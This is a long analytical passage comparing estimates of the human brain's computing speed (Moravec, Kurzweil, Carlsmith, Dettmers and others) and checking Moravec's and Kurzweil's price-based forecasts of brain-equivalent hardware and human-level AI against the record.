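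Cotra then compared the computation each would use. She put the child's brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate of the brain's speed, and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. She concluded that the model was "significantly more efficient at learning the game". Chollet's definition of efficiency concerns information instead, though he lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds that a definition could include.

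To turn her figures into totals, assume that the model produces 50 tokens a second and that both play for 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds:

child: 10^15 × 180,000 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP

model: 4 × 10^11 × 50 × 180,000 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

The model uses one-fiftieth of the child's computation. But before the game, the model had already gone through pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, and the child had lived for ten years. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, in which the child's brain did about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic hasn't published a total for Fable's pretraining, so this estimate assumes 15 trillion tokens, the figure for Meta's model. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, which gives 3 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

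| What is counted | Child (FLOP) | Model (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game only | 1.8 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^18 | Model uses 50 times less |
| The game and the child's earlier life | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^18 | Model uses about 90,000 times less |
| The game and the model's pretraining | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Model uses 100,000 times more |
| The game and both | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Model uses nearly 60 times more |

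Counting only one learner's past is unfair. Counting neither suits Cotra's purpose, because she wanted to know how well a model improves while it plays, with its weights fixed. An employer deciding whether to give a trained model a new task would also count neither, since someone else has already paid for the pretraining and it serves millions of other tasks. Counting both is right for asking whether engineers have found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, and on these assumptions they haven't.

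The one-fiftieth figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain's speed is 10^13 FLOP/s, the child uses half as much computation as the model. The calculation leaves out the computation the model needs to read the screen. If the model reads ten new tokens for every one it writes, and each token takes the same computation, its advantage falls from 50-fold to less than fivefold.

Pokémon is also a poor test of learning something new. FireRed came out in 2004, and players have published many guides to it, which a model may have read in training. Cotra chose Slay the Spire 2 for her harder prediction, about matching a top player with 50 hours' practice, partly because there was less about it to memorise. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten one of that game's daily challenges, although the game came out after the model's training data ends. In August, Cotra still judged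 that no AI had matched such a player.

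## How much computing the brain does

The 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra used for a child's brain matches the central estimate in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2020 after consulting more than 30 experts. Other published figures run from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Part of this enormous spread comes from ignorance about the brain, but much of it arises because researchers have been answering different questions:

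- **Parts:** how much computation would it take to simulate the brain's physical parts, such as its synapses or molecules?
- **Functions:** how much would it take to do the job of each region, such as finding the edges in an image, without copying its cells?
- **Abilities:** how much would it take to do the tasks people can do, by any method at all?

Estimates of how much computing a system does can differ widely depending on whether they count the operations needed to simulate its parts or to reproduce its results. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers can contain more than 20,000 transistors. A program that simulated every transistor would do thousands of operations to get a result that an ordinary computer can get with one.

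Forecasters mostly care about abilities, but studying a brain can show only how much computation is enough to produce them. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, a builder knows that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec worked on robot vision, so he could compare his programs with the eye. In the calculation that Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out, each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. In MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, this gives:

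retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

At this level of precision, forecasters usually treat one instruction as one FLOP.

Moravec estimated the computing needed to perform the brain's functions. His total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He thought that was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate instead assumed efficient programs that do the combined work of about a thousand neurons.

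Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10^12. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. The last tenfold increase came from scaling by volume instead of neuron count, while the estimate for the retina stayed the same. Scaling by neuron count is also imprecise, since the counts in Moravec's 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000, which would give 10^12 rather than 10^13.

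Carlsmith tried five ways of scaling up from the retina, applying them to Moravec's figure and to two newer artificial neural networks that other researchers had trained to predict the pulses real retinal cells send to the brain. He roughly calculated that running enough of these networks to cover a whole human retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's retina | Whole brain, from the neural networks |
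|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

The networks need at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed for the retina. He did leave out much of what it does. It also adapts to changes in light, anticipates motion and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. But predicting every cell's pulses is a harder task than detecting edges and movements, and nobody has shown that it takes networks this large. Carlsmith therefore treats the higher figures as weak evidence. (He also scaled up from programs that classify images, which gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.)

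The retina is also unusual among brain regions because it does one specialised job and probably changes less with learning. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called his method "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec checked his result against chess. He estimated that Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal at chess, so if that figure was right, Kasparov's brain used its computing power about 1/30 as efficiently as the machine. Moravec found this plausible for a task as unnatural for the brain as chess, and took it as support for his estimate.

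Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his estimate of the brain's, so the result can't confirm either speed. If the brain ran at 10^16 operations per second, the efficiency would be about 1/3,000, and at 10^13 it would be about 1/3. Both sound plausible too. The comparison rules out only speeds below about 3 × 10^12, and only if a brain can't play chess more efficiently than Deep Blue did.

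With better software, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 while examining about 8 million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. By Moravec's reasoning, the estimate of the brain's computing power should then have fallen sharply, although the champions' brains were presumably much the same.

Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation performs less than one instruction per second. If the brain runs at 10^14 instructions per second, it is less than one hundred-trillionth as efficient as a computer at arithmetic. Since efficiency varies this much between tasks, an efficiency of 1/30 for chess is hardly evidence for any particular brain speed.

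Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so by that ratio a machine with as much memory as the brain would run at 100 million MIPS, which matches his estimate. But the ratio reflected what computer buyers found convenient, and AI hardware has since departed from it. The V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith uses for comparison, does 10^14 FLOP/s with about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, less than 1/3,000 of what Moravec's ratio requires.

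### Counting synapses and pulses

The most common method starts from the brain's connections:

operations per second = synapses × pulses reaching each synapse per second × operations per pulse

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per connection per second. In 2005 he settled on 10^16 per second for reproducing the brain's functions, deliberately higher than the 10^14 to 10^15 he got by scaling up from single regions. He allowed up to 10^19 for a copy detailed enough to preserve someone's personality, assuming 1,000 calculations per pulse.

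A rate of 200 pulses per second is much too high for an average neuron, because pulses use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith assumes 0.1 to 1. If only the firing rate is changed to that range, Kurzweil's 1999 calculation gives 10^13 to 10^14 calculations per second.

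Carlsmith's low estimate allows one FLOP per pulse. A pulse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can represent this with one addition. His high estimate allows 100 FLOP per pulse, to cover details such as the gradual opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, which take 40 FLOP in one model. He thought a similar allowance would also cover learning.

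low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 pulses per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 synapses × 1 pulse per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

A simulation must also calculate when each neuron fires. For 100 billion neurons, this takes about 10^13 FLOP/s with the simple units of artificial networks, 10^15 with a model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many natural firing patterns, and 10^17 with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe electric currents through the cell membrane. The brain has other kinds of signal, including chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells. Carlsmith expected these to add little to the total, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than pulses.

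The main reason his range might be too low is that it assumes the program does nothing at a synapse until a pulse arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At 1,000 steps a second and one FLOP per synapse per step, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even without further detail.

The range might also be far too high, as Carlsmith illustrates with the V100 chip. An engineer who didn't understand the chip might count one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at each of its billion clock ticks per second. She would get 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200,000 times what the chip really does. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing in the same way, since in some recordings about ten variables capture most of the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons.

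Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match human abilities, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. For the narrower case of a model with a counterpart for every neuron and synapse, he gave a 45% chance that 10^15 would be enough and a 75% chance that 10^17 would. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general.

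### Computation inside the neuron

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that methods like Kurzweil's miss most of what neurons do. He estimated that the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, 100,000 times Kurzweil's 10^16. Dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can produce their own electrical spikes, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches, so he compared a single neuron to a whole image-recognition network with several layers. He added that proteins inside a neuron process information even when it isn't firing, and that neurons switch genes on and off in response to their activity. He called his estimate a lower bound because it left out most of this chemistry.

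Later work on dendrites partly supported him. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. Carlsmith calculates that such a network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

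But predicting a system can take much more computation than the system itself does. For example, meteorologists use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues also expected that a smaller network might work.

Dendrites may add less computation than Dettmers supposed, because they branch like a tree. In the simplest model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a program simulating the neuron adds up the inputs (1,000 FLOP) and passes the total through one function (10 FLOP), for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own function, the program does the same 1,000 additions, applies ten more functions (100 FLOP) and combines the ten results (10 FLOP), for a total of 1,120 FLOP. The neuron can then do more complicated things with 11% more computation. Dendrites add more than this if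 the program has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, even when few pulses arrive.

Proteins and genes are a weaker reason for a high estimate. Many of the chemical processes that Dettmers describes take seconds or minutes, so a program might need to update them only rarely. He also repeats the rate of 200 pulses per second. His estimate is a reasonable guess at the computing needed to simulate neurons in detail, but he doesn't show that a machine would need all that detail to match what people can do.

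### Simulating the brain in more and more detail

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying a whole brain in software gives separate figures for different levels of detail:

| What the program represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Pulses of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Chemical reactions inside cells | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

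These figures differ by 28 orders of magnitude because they describe different programs. Most participants at a workshop on the subject thought the right level of detail lay between individual pulses and chemical reactions, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25. The participants probably took the project more seriously than most neuroscientists do.

Sandberg and Bostrom were interested in *emulation*, which is a stricter standard than matching a person's abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain the difference. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation has to produce its answers through the same internal causes as the brain, so it would either recall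 the event or report that it had no such memory.

Some groups have already run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues reported a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The model ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer, which could do 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it in real time on the same kind of machine would therefore take about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Yet if each synapse receives one pulse per second and each pulse takes one FLOP, 5.4 trillion synapses need only 5.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a million times less.

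More detailed neurons and more frequent updates probably explain some of that gap. Idle hardware may explain another part. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are now memory and the links between processors, so a computer's top speed can greatly overstate how much arithmetic a simulation does.

In 2023, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its activity resembled a person's brain scans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, but it didn't have that person's abilities. No map of the synapses in a human brain exists, so the researchers estimated the connections from scans.

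Simulations of much smaller nervous systems also fall short. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith noted that nobody had built a model that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and that computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. By 2025 researchers had models that reproduced particular behaviours. Until a simulation of some animal succeeds, nobody can say which row of Sandberg and Bostrom's figures is right.

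### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a way to set an upper limit without knowing how the brain works. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on temperature. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. The brain uses about 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second. An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one and so erases at least one bit. A computer with the brain's temperature and power supply could therefore do no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 if each operation erased eight bits.

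But the brain doesn't do FLOPs, and in principle a system can compute without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. To turn Landauer's limit into a limit on how much computing a machine needs, Carlsmith must assume that one FLOP can replace any useful operation for which the brain uses this minimum of energy. Most of the experts he asked thought this assumption was likely to hold, because the brain uses far more energy than the minimum, with a single pulse in the cortex releasing more than ten billion times as much.

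The limit makes it very unlikely that matching human abilities requires 10^25 FLOP/s, but it doesn't refute Sandberg and Bostrom's higher figures. A program that simulates the brain's chemistry could need that much, over a thousand times the limit, because it also has to calculate physical details that may make no difference to what the brain computes.

Another approach compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used a standard test that measures how many links in a network a computer can follow per second. Counting each pulse that crosses a synapse as one link, AI Impacts estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight top supercomputers did about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they followed per second. At that ratio, the brain would do 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

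The AI Impacts estimate assumes that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers. It also isn't independent of the synapse method, since both start from the number of pulses crossing synapses. The synapse method multiplies that number by 1 to 100, and AI Impacts in effect multiplies it by 500 to 600.

Comparisons with a single chip are no more reliable. By one rough estimate, the V100 moves data at least as fast as the brain, which suggests the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s or less. But matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, so a comparison based on memory would give a far higher figure. Carlsmith puts little weight on any of these results.

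### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10^18 by another. The first method multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per pulse and by 1,000 to 2,000 pulses per second, the fastest a neuron can fire given the short rest it needs after each pulse. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, the same formula gives about 10^13 to 10^15. The first method's result is therefore a theoretical maximum, which a real brain could not sustain on its energy supply.

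*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes 10^15 from Carlsmith as the speed needed to match the brain's competence "in a brain-like way". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a unit for measuring the computing power of civilisations, and reports that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17. It describes the unit as a convenient reference and doesn't claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

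| Source | Operations per second | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1980s and 1990s | 10^13, then 10^14 | Functions |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Functions |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Up to 10^19 | Parts, in enough detail to preserve a personality |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^15 to 10^43 | Parts, at different levels of detail |
| Dettmers, 2015 | At least 10^21 | Parts |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17, with 10^15 probably enough | Abilities |
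| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | 9 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^18 | Parts, at the highest possible firing rate |

Carlsmith's range is the most useful of these for forecasting human-level AI because it concerns what a machine can do. But he bases it mainly on the brain's parts, and a machine that works differently might need much less computing.

The range is also wide enough to affect forecast dates. If computing power doubles every two years, computers would reach the high end nearly 27 years after the low end.

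## Forecasts based on the price of a brain-equivalent computer

A brain-equivalent computer is a machine whose speed matches some estimate of the brain's speed. Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast when such a machine would cost about $1,000, and both expected human-level AI within ten or twenty years of that date. Computer speeds and prices are on record, so the hardware part of these forecasts is fairly easy to check.

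### Moravec's dates

In 2004 Moravec looked back on thirty years of changing forecasts. In the early 1970s he was writing vision programs for a PDP-10, a computer that ran at about 1 MIPS. His supervisor, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field only needed better theories. Moravec disagreed because the PDP-10 was far too slow to do even simple vision in real time.

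He then estimated that the brain performs 10^12 operations per second. When he wrote up the argument in 1974, the price of a transistor had been falling 100-fold every decade, and Intel had begun to put a whole computer on one chip. A million such chips wired together might reach that speed. He thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and that programmers could develop the software on it as it grew.

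A few years later, Moravec (1978) predicted in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that a much smaller budget would be enough. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and that a million of these would match a brain. He expected prices to fall 100-fold in five years and another tenfold in the next five, so the million computers would cost $1 million in total by the late 1980s. This forecast failed. By the figures in his 1998 paper, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so $1 million bought roughly a thousandth of the computing power his forecast required.

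By the end of the 1970s Moravec had given up on an Apollo programme for AI. He still thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a big enough supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely to him. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he raised his estimate of the brain to 10^13 and extended the historical fall in prices. If the trend continued, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the second forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.)

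In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's speed again, to 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. His forecast date barely moved, because computing prices were now falling faster. He reported that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs typically ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take 17.6 doublings. They would reach that speed in 2016 if each doubling took a year, 2024 if it took 18 months and 2033 if it took two years. Moravec forecast cheap brain-equivalent machines in the 2020s.

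Moravec expected human-level ability somewhat later than brain-equivalent hardware. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted robots with the general competence of people between 2030 and 2040. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities.

### Why Moravec looked at price

The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were, by Moravec's estimate, within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to match it within ten years, but he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI. Their owners needed them for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could run, while plenty of people could already do human work. He thought a machine that only did what a person can do would make economic sense once its "brain" cost about $1,000.

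The history of AI research supported this. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s, $100,000 computers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each dollar bought more computing, but researchers spent less on each machine, so a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Moravec compared this to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 machines could hardly get cheaper, so they got faster, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

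Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. In a reply to critics on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec added that only a handful of supercomputers existed during the long stall. Most of them were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines.

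Slow computers also slowed software development. In the 1970s Moravec's program for steering a vehicle by camera took several minutes to process each image. He often had to run it on tens of images to see whether a change had helped, so one test could take hours. He couldn't reasonably try any idea that made the program ten times slower.

This is a good explanation of why AI progressed slowly before 1990, but Moravec was wrong about who would later pay for the computing. Companies now train their best models on some of the largest computers in the world. He came close to foreseeing this in 1998, when he pointed out that a robot's software can be copied. A manufacturer could train it on a supercomputer with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robot's own computer, then install the result in huge numbers of robots. Similarly, an expensive machine is worth using for AI because millions of customers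 share the cost. Those customers don't need a brain-equivalent computer at home, because they can use the company's over the internet.

### The dispute over 2010

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a conversation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) in which Moravec announces in 1988 that "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI". Yudkowsky treats this as an early failure of forecasts based on the brain's computing power. *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists Moravec's 1988 prediction under 2010.

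Several readers objected in the comments below Yudkowsky's piece. The AI researcher Paul Christiano traced the date to the sentence about supercomputers, which concerns only hardware and also gives 2030 for a personal computer. From the surrounding text, he thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed a section of the book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. He took it to refer to the computing power of a personal computer. Two pages later, Moravec describes the robots of "half a century" ahead, or about 2038, which would reason far better than people and see and move about as well as we do.

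Another commenter, the writer Gwern, cited the 1998 paper, which forecasts cheap hardware and treats it as a precondition for the research. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have updated a wrong argument by then, after ten years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. The 1994 talk is evidence against this, because Moravec was already forecasting human-level robots for 2030 to 2040 only six years after the book, long before a forecast for 2010 could have failed.

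The critics are right about what Moravec wrote. He predicted a fast enough supercomputer in 2010 if the trend continued, and expected machines to match people around 2028 to 2038. His forecast implies human-level AI in 2010 only if it arrives as soon as any computer in the world is fast enough, an assumption he rejects in his argument about price. Yudkowsky could have cited a real failure from the 1978 essay, where Moravec hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

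### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil used much the same price curve but assumed that the brain was faster. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he estimated its speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. In a 2001 essay he gave the date as 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he lowered the figure to 10^16 and forecast $1,000 machines of that speed by around 2020 with specialised chips, or by 2025 if general-purpose computers followed the trend.

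Kurzweil has not changed his date for human-level AI. His 1999 book predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and his 2005 book kept that date. He repeated the forecast in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), and it is also the subject of his bet with Kapor. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page that collects his recent statements, he said he had used the price curve to arrive at 2029.

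Kurzweil explains the curve by his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each generation of computers makes the next one easier to design. He calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one roughly every 16 months.

### When supercomputers reached 10^13 and 10^14

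Sources disagree about when supercomputers first reached 10^13 operations per second, partly because they define speed in different ways. The TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers gives a theoretical peak speed and a measured speed for each machine. The peak is the speed the machine would reach if every part of it did arithmetic all the time. The measured speed comes from Linpack, a standard test in which the computer solves a very large set of equations.

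Japan's Earth Simulator was the first computer to exceed 10^13 operations per second in TOP500's test. It reached 35.86 trillion in June 2002 (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*), almost five times the measured speed of IBM's ASCI White. ASCI White, which took first place in November 2000 according to R&D World, had a peak of 12.3 trillion but a measured speed of 7.2 trillion (TOP500, 2002). A footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says the 10^13 threshold was passed in 2008, which is six years too late, and the fastest computer passed 10^15 that year.

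*Fastest supercomputer by year* shows that IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 in 2005 and Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's 10^16 in 2011.

Moravec's forecast for 2010 also included a price of $10 million. Virginia Tech met the forecast at least five years early. By 2004, it had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

### What $1,000 buys

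In a home computer, the graphics card does the most arithmetic per dollar. *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a forum post that compares prices from around 2023, lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 card at $1,600 and 82.58 trillion operations per second, or 5.2 × 10^13 per $1,000. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, provides 1.3 × 10^14 per $1,000. Newer home cards have not improved much on this measure. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion operations per second, again 5.2 × 10^13 per $1,000.

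These figures depend on the precision of the arithmetic. The post gives the 4090's 8-bit speed as 82.58 trillion, but that is its speed with 32-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the card at about eight times that speed with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but often work well for neural networks. Using the 8-bit speed raises the figure to about 4 × 10^14 per $1,000.

Inflation makes the old forecasts of a $1,000 computer easier to meet. In today's money, the $1,000 is about $2,800 for a forecast made in 1988, $2,000 for one made in 1998 and $1,700 for one made in 2005. But a graphics card isn't a complete computer, and the rest of the machine can easily cost another $1,000.

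MIPS and FLOP/s also measure different things. Moravec counted instructions, which include storing a number in memory as well as adding two numbers, on a processor that can run any program. FLOP/s counts only arithmetic, and a graphics card reaches its full speed only when it does the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. A home processor with 16 cores that each complete four instructions per cycle, at five billion cycles per second, does:

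16 × 4 × 5 × 10^9 = 3.2 × 10^11 instructions per second = 320,000 MIPS

That is about 1/300 of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec said in 1998 were needed, so home computers are still far short on a strict count of instructions. Counting arithmetic operations seems fairer to him, because he based his estimate on detecting edges and movement. That task repeats the same few steps for every part of an image, which graphics cards do very well.

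| Forecast | Requirement | Expected | Outcome, counting arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | A million small computers' worth of power for $1 million | About 1988 | About 1,000 times too little in 1990 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 in a $1,000 computer | By 2030 | About 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a cheap home computer | 2020s | By 2022 with 8-bit numbers, 2025 with 32-bit |
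| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 in a $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 in a $1,000 computer | 2020 to 2025 | Not yet |

At the prices in the forum post, $1,000 bought between 1/190 and 1/80 of Kurzweil's 10^16. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every 16 months, it would take another eight to ten years to reach his figure. Moravec's hardware forecasts came true and Kurzweil's did not, mainly because Moravec assumed the brain was 100 times slower. If the brain needs 10^16, Moravec was right about the price of computing but underestimated how much computing the brain requires.

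Moravec's 1998 forecast was wrong about memory, however. The RTX 4090 has 24,000 megabytes, about 1/4,000 of the 100 million megabytes he thought a brain-equivalent machine would need.

### What AI could do at those dates

AI was nowhere near human level when supercomputers reached Moravec's estimates. In 2004 the American military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none finished. A later edition of *Rise of the Robots* reports that driverless cars completed a desert course in 2005 and drove in urban traffic in 2007. Chatbots were still failing five-minute Turing tests in 2008.

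By about 2017, when a home computer could do 10^13 operations per second, programs had beaten the best human players at Go and were good at recognising photographs and speech, but none could hold an open-ended conversation. By 2025, when a home graphics card could do 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, language models could write essays and working programs and pass as human in typed conversation. A year later they were proving famous theorems, and the best of them completed 41% of a set of freelance projects.

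So the large gains in ability came when cheap computers reached Moravec's figures, about twenty years after supercomputers did. This only loosely fits his view that price matters, because the models behind those gains were neither trained nor run on $1,000 machines. Cotra's rough figure for a leading model was 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At that rate, a 10^14 FLOP/s computer could in theory produce 250 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks. But a model of that size needs about 200 billion bytes of memory even when its weights are stored as 8-bit numbers, more than eight times what the RTX 4090 holds.

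The dates Kurzweil and Moravec forecast, 2029 and 2040, are still in the future. Kurzweil's looks much more plausible now than it did in 1999, though for different reasons than he gave. He expected the hardware to be cheap by then and the software to come largely from ever more detailed brain scans. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will probably run in data centres and have learned mostly from text.

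### What Moravec's robots were supposed to do

Moravec expected machines to reach human level through four generations of robots, each lasting about ten years. In 1999 he kept the sequence but raised the computing power for each generation.

| Generation | Dates in 1994 | MIPS in 1994 | MIPS in 1999 | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Does simple physical jobs by following fixed programs |
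| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learns from success, failure, praise and scolding |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Practises in simulation and learns by watching others |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30 million | 100 million | Reasons and carries out very general instructions |

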